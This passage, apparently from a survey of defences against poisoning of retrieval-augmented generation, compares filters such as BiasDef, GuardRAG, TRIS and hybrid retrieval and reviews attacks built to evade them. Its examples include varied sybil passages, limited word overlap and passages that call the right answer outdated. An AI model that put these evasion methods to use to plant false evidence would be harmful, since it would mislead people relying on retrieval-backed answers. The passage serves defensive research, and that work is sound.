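1. It scores each candidate for similarity to the query and for slant, using a direction computed from the candidates themselves.
2. It tries different similarity thresholds and compares the slants of the passages above and below each one. It places the boundary where the two groups differ most and suspects the passages above it.
3. It clears suspects whose slant resembles that of the other passages, as long as this makes the two groups more distinct.
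4. It adds passages whose embeddings lie close to the suspect group.
5. It deletes the suspects and returns the five most relevant passages that remain.

The difference in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of passages above and below the threshold that fall in the i-th range of slant. If the passages above all fall in one of three ranges and those below are spread evenly, KL is ln 3, or about 1.1. If both groups have the same spread, it is zero.

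BiasDef removed every planted passage from the top five for about 73% of questions. Wu and Saxena report that it admitted 15% fewer planted passages than the best alternative, BRRA, which merges the results of randomly altered queries. That comparison looks unreliable because BRRA's reported shares of planted passages may contain a scaling error. They are almost exactly a fifth of the shares without a defence, yet BRRA's answers shifted as much as undefended answers did. On average, BiasDef admitted nearly 50% fewer planted passages than SMART.

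On clean queries, BiasDef lowered the share of relevant passages found from 64% to 55%. It also added 465 milliseconds per query, which is little compared with the several seconds the generator took. The loss of relevant passages is harder to avoid, because a genuine passage can be both highly relevant and strongly opinionated.

The filter works best when planted passages are both closer to the query and more extreme than all the genuine ones. About three quarters of the planted passages met both conditions. With ten planted per question, roughly 10% of these got through, compared with almost a third of the others. When the attacker planted only one passage and it did not meet both conditions, it got through 86% to 93% of the time. An attacker who knows about BiasDef could therefore write milder passages. These passages would presumably shift the answer less, but Wu and Saxena did not test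 by how much.

### Viewpoint quotas and false balance

Limits on similarity, source and viewpoint fail in different ways:

| Limit on | Attack it suits | How an attacker avoids it | Genuine text most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Near-identical passages | Vary the wording and arguments | Corroborating passages |
| Source | Many passages from one identity | Create more identities | An authority that holds most of the answer |
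| Viewpoint | Passages that all take one side | Write milder passages, or imitate a neglected view | Relevant passages with strong opinions |

Ten true but one-sided passages, two from each of five domains, would satisfy a cap of two per source, and MMR would remove only some of them. BiasDef is more likely to detect them. The source cap and MMR are better suited to repeated copies of one false fact from a single account, and Wu and Saxena don't claim that BiasDef works against other attacks.

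A viewpoint quota goes further than BiasDef by reserving places for each side. Suppose nineteen of twenty candidate passages report that a treatment doesn't work, and one, ranked eighteenth, claims that it does. With k = 5, ranking by relevance would exclude that passage, but a quota of one place per view would include it. If two passages supported the claim, an almost equal split would give it two of the five places, and the answer might present a settled question as an open one.

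A quota for each viewpoint also makes an attack easier. Normally a planted passage must outrank the fifth-best genuine one. Under a quota, it only has to outrank other passages that take the same view, and an attacker who invents a view has no competitors. Wu and Saxena suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could plant conflicting passages to make the generator's answer vague or contradictory.

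No published study appears to have tested viewpoint quotas against poisoning. A cautious design would use them only for questions with a real dispute, set a minimum relevance, and require support from several verified sources before including a view. The prompt could also include the number of sources supporting each view, so that the generator doesn't treat one passage per side as equal support.

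Following the majority carries the opposite risk of suppressing a legitimate minority view. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) left voting defences out of their tests in *DiscourseFlip* for this reason, arguing that such defences amplify polarisation.

The attack by Gong and colleagues also exposes a limit of any rule that examines one query at a time. It plants ten documents to influence answers to a network of related questions, 146 per topic on average. For instance, an attacker trying to damage opinion of a company might target questions about its suppliers and competitors. Each list of results may contain only one or two planted documents, so a source cap or a similarity rule would have little repetition to act on. Gong and colleagues did not test source caps.

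With Llama 3.1 and the BGE retriever, 27% of answers moved in the attacker's direction when the attacker tried to promote the topic and 33% when the attacker tried to discredit it. With Qwen's embedding model, the figures were 12% and 14%. Some of this movement is noise. In one comparison with the Qwen embeddings, PoisonedRAG's passages reached the top five for only 0.8% of questions, yet 4.5% of the answers moved.

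Instructing the generator to stay neutral on the main topic left about 60% of the attack's reach intact, because many of the affected questions did not mention that topic. GRADA, a re-ranker that demotes passages resembling the query but few of the other candidates, also gave only partial protection, reducing the share of questions with a planted document in the results from 63% to 41%. Its rule is nearly the reverse of MMR's, since it favours passages that resemble others.

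### Keyword and embedding retrieval together

Hybrid retrieval adds diversity of method. It scores each passage both by its embedding and by the words it shares with the query, so a planted passage has to do well on both. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescales the two scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and combines them:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

Here v is the embedding score, b is the BM25 keyword score, and α is the weight on v. Suppose a planted passage optimised for embeddings has v = 1 and b = 0.1, while a clean passage has v = 0.8 and b = 0.9. At α = 0.7, the clean passage ranks higher, with a score of 0.83 against 0.73. If the attacker also copies the question's words and raises b to 1, the planted passage scores 1 and ranks first.

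Thornton's attack plants two documents that must be retrieved together. In 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers, both documents reached the top five 38% of the time with embeddings alone and never with hybrid retrieval. However, 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Thornton then adapted the attack to both scoring methods and reports a success rate of 20% to 44%. This measure is stricter than the one that fell from 38% to 0%, because an attack counts as an overall success only if the pair also stays out of the results for most harmless queries. The table shows the two measures separately.

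| Attack and retriever | Both documents retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
| Original attack, hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted attack, hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Adapted attack, hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Adapted attack, hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

Hybrid retrieval never kept out the adapted attack's documents. However, Thornton ran only 25 adapted attacks at each setting, on a sample of 2,000 documents where planted text had less competition. Thornton did not run a matching test with embeddings alone, so the results don't show whether hybrid retrieval still made the adapted attack harder.

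Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but these results favour 0.7, because the original attack failed at all three settings and the adapted one was least successful at 0.7. The effect of each setting on ordinary retrieval quality has not been measured. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the original pair was always retrieved, with or without hybrid retrieval.

An attack that copies the question needs no such adaptation, as the SciFact tests by Sung and colleagues showed with a hybrid retriever.

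### A second-stage re-ranker

A re-ranker adds another judgement of relevance. The first retriever supplies candidates, and a cross-encoder reads each one together with the query and reorders them. *SilentRetrieval* tests this defence against one planted document per question, using 361,000 Natural Questions passages and Llama 2 as the generator. In the adapted attacks, the attacker also optimised the document against the re-ranker, and against keyword matching where the system used hybrid retrieval.

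| Retrieval | Planted document in top ten | In top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% |
| Embeddings and re-ranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid and re-ranker | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Embeddings and re-ranker, adapted attack | 79.4% | not reported | 51.2% |
| Hybrid and re-ranker, adapted attack | 71.6% | not reported | 44.1% |

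In each of the first four rows, attack success is about three quarters of the top-five figure. The defences therefore helped by keeping the document out of the context. They did not much change how likely the generator was to follow the document once it was there.

Hybrid retrieval alone helped much less here than in Thornton's first test. The attacker takes the passage the retriever ranks first for the question, edits it and adds a false claim, so the planted document probably keeps many of the question's keywords. A cross-encoder is similarly limited because it scores relevance, and the planted document is largely relevant.

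The re-ranker added 120 milliseconds per query. A re-ranker ten times larger lowered the top-ten figure further, from 73.2% to 68.4%, but took 340 milliseconds. Adapting the attack raised the attacker's computing time per document from 15 minutes to 42 when the system used the re-ranker, and to 51 when it also used hybrid retrieval. The adapted attack targeted the same small re-ranker that the system used, so its success against a larger or undisclosed one is unknown.

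## Deleting suspicious groups of similar passages

Cluster pruning sorts the retrieved passages into groups and deletes the most suspicious group entirely. It treats similarity between passages as evidence that somebody planted them together. Diversity rules only treat similar passages as redundant, so they usually leave one poisoned passage behind. A mistake in cluster pruning does more harm than one in MMR, because the filter can delete every passage that supports the right answer.

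Groups of similar passages are suspicious because of how attackers write them. PoisonedRAG uses one language model to write several passages giving the same false answer, whereas the genuine passages for a question usually have different authors. On MS-MARCO, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among clean ones. The setup probably widened the gap, since each clean set held one passage with the answer and several that were only loosely related. Clean passages that all report the same fact would be more alike.

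### Three earlier filters

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, which sorts vectors around a fixed number of centres. K-means produces two groups even when every passage is clean, so TrustRAG also checks word overlap within a group before deleting it. In a second stage, the generator writes out relevant information from its training and uses it to resolve conflicts among the remaining passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, clustering alone cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97–99% to 6–7%, and both stages together cut it to 2–6%. Against planted instructions, clustering alone left a success rate of 52–67%, and most of the reduction came from the second stage.

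Kim and colleagues' system, RAGDefender, allows for the poisoned group to be either the larger or the smaller one. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups and finds the five most distinctive words in the results. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, it takes the larger group to be poisoned, and otherwise the smaller. It then deletes as many passages as that group contains, choosing those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. For questions that need several facts, it instead sets the number to delete by counting the passages that are unusually similar to the rest. On Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%.

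Each of the two groups has at least one member, so on single-fact questions RAGDefender always deletes at least one passage. This did little harm in the clean tests, where accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and did not change with the other models. Kim and colleagues also report inconsistent performance with more than ten retrieved passages, which limits how many extra passages an operator can retrieve.

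*EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds sentences that closely match the question and compares the text around them. This surrounding text tends to be similar across poisoned passages, because a model wrote them from one template. The filter also adds bait, samples that resemble known poisoned passages, so that even a single planted passage has something to cluster with. In tests with one planted instruction, bait cut attack success from 35% to 0%. With five planted passages, attack success never exceeded 3% for either false claims or planted instructions. However, the bait has to resemble the attack, and the clustering radius needs tuning for each dataset.

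### How GuardRAG chooses a group

*GuardRAG*, published in October 2026 by Jiao, Wei and colleagues, sets a new boundary between groups for every query. For a system that normally uses five passages, it works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten candidates.
2. Compare every pair of embeddings. If two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, drop the lower-ranked one.
3. Find the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and sort these distances. Locate the largest gap between two consecutive values and take its midpoint as the threshold.
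4. Start with each passage in a group of its own and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, measuring closeness by the average distance between their members. Stop when the closest groups are further apart than the threshold.
5. Score every group of three or more passages.
6. Delete the highest-scoring group and give the generator everything else. If no group has three members, delete nothing.

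Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score in step 5 is

S = cos(q, μ) · ln(n + 1) / σ

where q is the query vector, μ the centre of the group, n its size and σ the average distance of its members from the centre. A group therefore looks more suspicious if it is relevant, large and compact. Good evidence can have all of these properties too.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what title a football statistics body gave Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five poisoned passages contain "World's Best Defender" instead of "World's Best Goalkeeper". Their nearest-neighbour distances run from 0.32 to 0.36, and the next value is 0.61, so the threshold is about 0.49. The five poisoned passages form one group, the other five stay separate, and the generator answers correctly after that group is deleted.

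If the calculated threshold exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG sets it to zero, so no groups form and the deletion step removes nothing. Jiao and colleagues obtained this cap by averaging the distances between clean passages for 300 queries and multiplying by 0.8. An operator with a different embedding model or corpus would need to recalculate it.

On MS-MARCO, setting the threshold separately for each query removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the clean ones. A fixed threshold of 0.4 removed 18% and 7% respectively, and a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% and 24%.

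One or two planted passages can never form a deletable group because they fall below the minimum group size. Near-identical copies can escape for the same reason. If five poisoned passages all have a similarity above 0.98, step 2 reduces them to one, which step 6 cannot remove.

### What the filter adds to over-fetching

Jiao and colleagues separated the effect of retrieving more passages from the effect of deleting a group, using HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages per question.

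| Method | Passages retrieved | Attack success | Poison removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 76% | – | 22% |
| No filter | 10 | 74% | – | 26% |
| Clustering and deletion | 5 | 8% | 98% | 60% |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 100% | 86% |

Over-fetching alone did almost nothing to stop the attack, but once the filter had removed the poisoned passages, the extra candidates helped the generator find the right answer. Deleting three of five passages leaves two, which often don't contain the answer, while deleting three of ten leaves seven.

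The main tests used five poisoned passages per question and six generators, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. Each cell gives the results for HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, in that order. The last three columns show attack success.

| Attack | Poison removed | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 100%, 100%, 95% | 0%, 0%, 6% | 3%, 0%, 8% | 6%, 2%, 8% |
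| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 99%, 98%, 87% | 3%, 0%, 10% | 4%, 3%, 16% | 8%, 14%, 20% |
| POISONCRAFT | 99%, 98%, 99% | 3%, 13%, 7% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 7%, 3% |

GuardRAG acts before generation, so it removes the same share of poisoned passages whichever model writes the answer. Differences between the models come from how they handle the poisoned passages that remain. Jiao and colleagues don't report undefended results for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2, so the filter's contribution is hard to judge for those models. For GPT-4o, they report that black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 23% to 40% of questions without a filter and 0% to 8% with one.

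The attacker's text appeared in 13% of GPT-5's answers on Natural Questions, but 99% of the answers were accurate, so at least 12% must have contained both that text and the right answer. This can happen with POISONCRAFT, which promotes a website alongside a correct answer.

GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per query on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 11.3 seconds for ReliabilityRAG, the defence that looks for agreement among passages. Jiao and colleagues report no time for an undefended system, so the filter's share of the delay is unknown. GuardRAG makes no extra calls to a language model, and deleting passages shortens the prompt. GuardRAG used about 408 tokens per query, roughly a fifth of ReliabilityRAG's total.

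### When the correct passages agree

Jiao and colleagues also ran the filter on results that contained no poison. They added near-identical copies of correct passages in one version and paraphrases in another. The last two columns show the average number of passages each step removed per query.

| Clean results | Accuracy | Clean passages removed | By duplicate filter | By group deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
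| Unmodified | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0 | 3.56 |

The copies did no harm because the duplicate filter kept only one of each, so fewer groups were large enough to delete. The paraphrases were too different for the duplicate filter to catch but similar enough to form compact groups. News reports of one event would often form such groups too, as would several medical pages giving the same dose.

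The filter removed 11.4% of the clean passages when there was no attack, but only 3% under the black-box attack on HotpotQA. This is probably because GuardRAG deletes at most one group per query. During an attack that group is usually the poison, whereas without one, any group it deletes is clean. An operator who measures false positives only on attacked queries will therefore underestimate them. The clean tests also lack an undefended baseline, so they don't show how much the filter reduced accuracy.

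Accuracy can fail to show that GuardRAG has deleted correct passages. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, the retriever returned five poisoned passages, four that correctly gave Lehigh County, and an irrelevant apartment listing. The listing's distance from its nearest neighbour was 0.82, while the largest such distance among the other nine passages was 0.57. The threshold would have been about 0.47 without the listing, but this gap raised it to 0.697, just under the cap, and the other nine passages merged into one group. GuardRAG deleted them and left only the listing.

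The generator still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training data, and the test counted this as a success. For a question about a company's internal policy, the generator would have had no such training data to rely on.

### Poison that does not form one group

Jiao and colleagues tested two attacks meant to break up the poisoned group. In one, they split five poisoned passages into sets of three and two with different content. GuardRAG cut this attack's success rate from 76% to 6% and removed 99% of the poisoned passages.

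That last figure suggests that the split did not work as intended. GuardRAG deletes only one group, so if the clustering had kept the two sets apart, it could have removed at most three of the five passages, or 60%. The duplicate filter could have removed others, but only if they were nearly identical. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker successfully separates the sets.

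The stronger attacker generated fifteen passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that still ranked well but were less concentrated. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted passages. The attack succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% without a defence, and accuracy was 64%. Spreading the passages out made them slightly less likely to be retrieved, with at least three reaching the top ten for 93% of questions instead of all of them. An attacker who searched beyond fifteen ready-made passages might succeed more often. *Divide and Doubt*, which gives each planted passage a different evidential role, also challenges the assumption that planted passages are similar to one another.

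RAGDefender has a similar weakness, but it still cut attack success on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15% when Kim and colleagues made the poisoned passages less similar to each other. When they planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different wrong answer, the filter cut attack success on Natural Questions from 99% to 18%.

### Keeping the largest group instead

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumption. The first layer of its filter re-embeds the retrieved passages with a second model, divides them into three groups with K-means and keeps the largest group. If there is no clear majority, it keeps every passage. A second layer removes passages whose first twenty tokens closely match the question. An optional third layer uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

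When five of the fifty retrieved passages were poisoned, the first two layers together cut the success rate of black-box attacks from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions. The question-matching layer alone cut it to 4%, while keeping the largest group cut it only to 33%.

The second embedding model was supposed to help because attackers fit their passages to the retriever's model. Munir and colleagues checked this by clustering with the retriever's model instead. Attack success was 33% with the retriever's model and 32% with the second model on Natural Questions, and 53% and 44% respectively on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they conclude that the second model did not cause the measured gain.

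Attackers can avoid the question-matching layer by paraphrasing the question at the start of each passage. On Natural Questions, this left nearly all the filtering to the clustering layer, and an average of 2.5 of the five poisoned passages survived. The two layers removed about 17 of the fifty passages per query, including about a third of the clean ones. Adding the language-model check reduced attack success from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

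Poisoned passages can also be grouped with clean ones. In one HotpotQA failure, a planted passage copied the style of the genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. The first layer kept it because it clustered with the clean passages, and the other two layers also failed to catch it.

### Poisoned majorities and minorities

Deleting the most suspicious group works when the attacker has planted at least three similar passages and the correct passages are more varied. Most of the candidate passages can be poisoned, provided that the list also contains some clean evidence. Keeping the largest group instead works when clean passages form that group, whether or not they are more varied than the poisoned ones.

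Three invented lists of ten candidates show how the rules differ. In each list, the poisoned passages form a separate group with a relevance of 0.88 and an average distance of 0.25 from the group's centre. The last list also has a group of five correct passages that report the same fact, with a relevance of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.28. The table shows what each rule leaves for the generator.

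| Candidates | Delete the top-scoring group | Keep the largest of three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 poisoned, 4 varied clean | 4 clean | 6 poisoned |
| 3 poisoned, 7 varied clean | 7 clean | At least 4 clean |
| 3 poisoned, 5 agreeing clean, 2 off-topic | 3 poisoned, 2 off-topic | 5 clean |

In the last list, GuardRAG's formula gives the poisoned group a score of 0.88 × ln 4 / 0.25 ≈ 4.88 and the correct group 0.80 × ln 6 / 0.28 ≈ 5.12. The filter deletes the correct group, which scores higher because it has more passages. If those passages were slightly more spread out, with an average distance of 0.30, their score would fall to about 4.78 and the filter would delete the poisoned group instead. A small difference in how authors phrase the same fact can reverse the outcome.

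Keeping the largest group can fail even when poisoned passages are not a majority. Suppose five of the ten candidates are poisoned and form one of the three groups. The five clean passages are split between the other two, so neither can have more than four members. The rule then keeps the poisoned passages, as would falling back to the whole list. TRIS still had an attack success rate of only 3% to 4% with ten candidates and five planted passages, probably because of the question-matching layer.

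With only five candidates, TRIS failed, and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Munir and colleagues blame K-means, which is unreliable on so few passages. Another likely cause is that the five planted passages took every place, leaving no clean group to keep. When TRIS filters out everything, it returns the original list, including the poisoned passages. Deleting a fully poisoned list doesn't help either. Kumar and Sahaym tested TrustRAG where poison filled the top five for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the generator with no passages for 84.

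Jiao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, although they use ReliabilityRAG, which also favours the majority, instead of TRIS. They gave every method the same ten candidates. The figures below are attack success rates averaged over the three datasets.

| Generator | Poisoned passages | No defence | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 31% | 41% | 3% |
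| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 71% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 | 81% | 40% | 5% |

With GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG did worse than no defence when half of the candidates were poisoned. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes passages that lie far from a consensus, has a similar limit. Attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time with one or two poisoned passages, but with four or more they succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

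These results favour deletion, but they come from attacks with closely matched passages. Neither GuardRAG nor TRIS systematically tests a few poisoned passages alongside a larger group of clean passages that agree with each other, which is when deletion is most dangerous.

RAGDefender's word test is meant to identify which group to distrust, but it can treat passages as coordinated when they merely agree. In the Macungie example, most of the passages contain the town's name, "Pennsylvania" and "County". If these were among the five distinctive words, the test would classify the larger group as poisoned. It would do the same if every passage were genuine, because any set of pages answering that question would share those words.

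Deleting documents from the corpus before any query carries less of this risk. *CleanBase* (2026) searches the whole corpus for malicious documents, and its experiments suggest that wrongly removing some benign ones matters little when others contain the same information. A filter that acts on a query's results can delete all the passages that agree, leaving none in the results to supply that information.

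Similarity between passages isn't enough to determine whether their authors coordinated, but source records can help. Five agreeing passages from one new account are more suspicious than five from separate, verified publishers. A filter could delete a group only when its members share an unverified source, and otherwise keep the group and label each passage with its source for the generator. None of these papers tested that rule, and it would miss an attacker who controls several verified sources.

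## Attacks that vary their passages or need only one

Duplicate filters, MMR and cluster pruning all depend on the attacker leaving several similar passages in the results. An attacker can evade these defences by making the passages differ from one another or by planting only one.

### Six wordings of one false answer

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested polymorphic sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as several sources that make the same claim in different words.

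Lee and Kim's benchmark, from July 2026, has 2,982 groups of six passages. Each group was written to support the same false answer to a question from Natural Questions or HotpotQA. A small language model wrote the passages, which are about 100 words each, and a larger model rejected any group in which three or more passages supported only the right answer. For comparison, Lee and Kim also made groups of six near-identical copies.

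The table shows what share of groups each filter flagged in a test on 500 questions, and how often each filter flagged a pair of legitimate passages on the same topic.

| Filter | Copies flagged | Varied groups flagged | Legitimate pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
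| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% for word overlap follows from how Lee and Kim built the groups. An early step removed groups with an overlap above 0.60, so a filter set at 0.60 had almost nothing left to catch. The average overlap was 0.27, so a filter would need a much lower threshold to catch most of the groups. Its effect on legitimate passages at that threshold is unknown.

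The embedding results are a better guide to what a defender can expect. Their detection and false-positive rates can't be compared directly, because detection is measured per group of six passages and false positives per pair, so a threshold of 0.95 may be a worse compromise than it appears. A list of ten passages contains 45 pairs. If all ten were legitimate passages on one topic, a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly flag an average of 0.8 pairs per list, and a threshold of 0.90 would flag 5.4. Flagging a group is also easier than removing it. If only two of the six passages are similar enough to exceed the threshold, a duplicate filter deletes one and leaves five.

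### What variation does to the answer

Lee and Kim also tested whether variation matters once the passages have reached the generator. They fixed the context at ten passages: six planted, two that supported the right answer and two others. The planted passages took the same six positions whether they were copies or varied, so the retriever could not affect the comparison. The generator was Qwen2.5-72B, and each of the 500 answers fell into one of four categories.

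| Outcome | Six copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The copies reduced accuracy slightly more but rarely produced the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker who only wants the system to fail could therefore use copies, and they would look almost harmless in a test that reported only attack success.

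Varied passages may succeed more often than copies because six different accounts look like independent confirmation. Another possibility is that a varied group has six chances to state the false answer clearly, whereas six copies of an unclear passage are all unclear. Labelling may also have contributed. For about a third of the groups from an early stage of construction, Lee and Kim changed the recorded target answer to match what most of the group's passages supported. If the copies did not get the same correction, some of their answers recorded as "other" were successes for the attacker.

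The result also comes from one generator and one mix of passages. Exact copies are an extreme case, and PoisonedRAG's passages fall somewhere between them and the varied groups.

When the retriever chose the passages, about four of the ten were planted. Across five generators, the attacker's answer appeared for 15% to 22% of questions, up from about 1% without an attack. PoisonedRAG's original tests reported rates of 90% or more. Lee and Kim counted only exact matches with the attacker's answer and used a small model to write the planted passages, so the gap doesn't show that variation weakens an attack.

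### When a diversity rule might help the attacker

If varied passages influence the generator more than copies do, a diversity re-ranker could give the attacker a more effective set of passages than ranking by relevance would. This is an inference, since Lee and Kim didn't test such a re-ranker.

Suppose an attacker plants two near-copies of each of five wordings, A to E. Their relevance falls in steps of 0.01, from 0.90 for the first copy of A to 0.81 for the second copy of E. Similarity is 0.95 between copies of the same wording and 0.60 between different wordings. The two best clean passages are the ones from the earlier MMR example, with relevance 0.80 and 0.78. Their similarity is 0.60 to each other and 0.55 to the planted text. Ranking by relevance fills the top five with two copies of A, two of B and one of C. MMR at λ = 0.5 picks one copy each of A, B and C, then a clean passage,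 then one copy of D.

The attacker has lost one place out of five, but the remaining four passages now give four different accounts instead of three. Whether this helps the attacker overall depends on how much the generator responds to the variety of accounts and how much to the number of passages. Lee and Kim held the number of planted passages fixed, so their experiment can't settle the question.

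Selecting for diversity doesn't help every attacker. When Wu and Saxena planted true but one-sided passages, MMR reduced both the number selected and the shift in the answers. The risk is greatest where the attacker has planned for diversity selection and the clean passages resemble one another, because MMR then removes corroborating evidence and keeps the varied poisoned passages.

### Diversity planned across the whole set

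The attack in *Divide and Doubt*, from September 2026, plants five passages for each question. Four support the false answer, using different document styles and different reasoning. The fifth questions the evidence for the right answer without naming that answer. The attacker completes all five without seeing any output from the target system or its defences.

The tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, five planted passages per question and k = 5. Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters generated the answers. The new attack was compared with PoisonedRAG, and the same model generated the passages for both. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate for PoisonedRAG, then for the new attack. SeCon-RAG, like TrustRAG, combines clustering with a check for conflicts, while RAGuard filters by perplexity and unusually high similarity to the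 query.

| Defence | HotpotQA, black-box | HotpotQA, white-box | Natural Questions, black-box | Natural Questions, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% → 90.7% | 90.3% → 91.0% | 89.7% → 87.7% | 95.0% → 93.3% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% → 29.0% | 2.3% → 36.3% | 4.0% → 18.3% | 3.3% → 26.7% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2.3% → 26.3% | 2.7% → 38.0% | 3.7% → 18.7% | 6.0% → 27.3% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% → 63.7% | 8.3% → 68.3% | 58.3% → 81.0% | 23.3% → 85.0% |
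| RAGDefender | 92.0% → 91.0% | 87.3% → 87.7% | 82.0% → 83.3% | 86.7% → 88.7% |

The planned variation made almost no difference to attack success when there was no defence. It helped most against filters, although TrustRAG still stopped most of the attacks. It also helped against some defences that don't filter passages. One of these is Astute-RAG, which has the generator combine the retrieved passages with its own knowledge. On HotpotQA, average attack success against Astute-RAG rose by 15 points in the black-box version and 9 in the white-box version.

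RAGDefender failed against both attacks, although it had cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 2% in its own paper. It probably failed because the system retrieved only five passages and the attacker planted five. In a separate run on HotpotQA, 98% of the new attack's passages reached the top five, so a filter had almost no clean evidence to keep. The tests therefore don't show how a filter would perform with over-fetching. TrustRAG can fall back on what the generator learned in training, but the tests measure attack success and not accuracy, so they don't show how often its answers were right.

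On HotpotQA, the new attack's black-box passages had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to one another, against 0.90 for PoisonedRAG's. But PoisonedRAG's white-box passages were just as spread out, at 0.70, and TrustRAG still held them to 2.3%, so spread in the embedding space can't fully explain why the new attack gets past the filters.

A separate ablation suggests that shared wording helps the defences detect poisoned passages. When the attacker limited word overlap between the passages, 90.5% of the retrieved poison survived the filter that TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG apply first, compared with 42.9% without the limits. The limits also raised attack success against the two defences from 26.5% to 43.6%, but hardly changed success without a defence. This fits the way TrustRAG works. It checks a cluster for shared phrases before deleting it, so passages that cluster together can still get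 through if they have few phrases in common.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The ablation rebuilt the passages and used only Qwen2.5-7B. In the main tests with that model, the full attack averaged 33% against the same two defences, about ten points below the ablation's figure. Each rate in the main tests comes from only 100 questions, and none of the generators was a large or proprietary model.

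The similarity figures in *Divide and Doubt* show roughly how much easier it would become to evade MMR, although the paper doesn't test that defence. If a clean passage has a similarity of 0.55 to the planted ones and λ is 0.7, then under the MMR condition given earlier, a planted passage with a similarity of 0.90 to its companions needs a relevance lead of about 0.15 to be selected ahead of the clean passage. At a similarity of 0.71, it needs a lead of about 0.07.

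The fifth passage, which raises doubt, increases attack success independently of variety. Replacing one supporting passage with it raised average attack success by 6 to 7 points, whether the attack planted two, three, four or five passages. The choice of retriever had a larger effect. When the system used DPR, an older embedding model, instead of Contriever, the share of planted passages in the top five fell from 86% to 43%, and average attack success fell from 59% to 41%.

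### One passage leaves nothing to compare

When an attacker plants only one passage per question, duplicate filters and GuardRAG have no similar planted passages to find, and source caps and MMR can also leave that passage in place.

The other four or nine retrieved passages may contradict the planted one, so in recent attacks the planted passage includes text that explains the contradiction away.

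CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, plants a passage claiming that the right answer is outdated and that newer information supports the false one. CorruptRAG-AS uses a fixed template, while CorruptRAG-AK has a language model turn the template into ordinary prose so that the passage can also affect related questions. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers and k = 5, the two versions succeeded for 92% to 98% of questions on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, compared with 69% to 83% for PoisonedRAG with a single passage.

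CorruptRAG's passage reads as a factual claim, so looking for instructions in retrieved text does little to detect it. GPT-4o-mini detected 83% to 96% of passages that contained a planted instruction, but at most 10% of CorruptRAG's.

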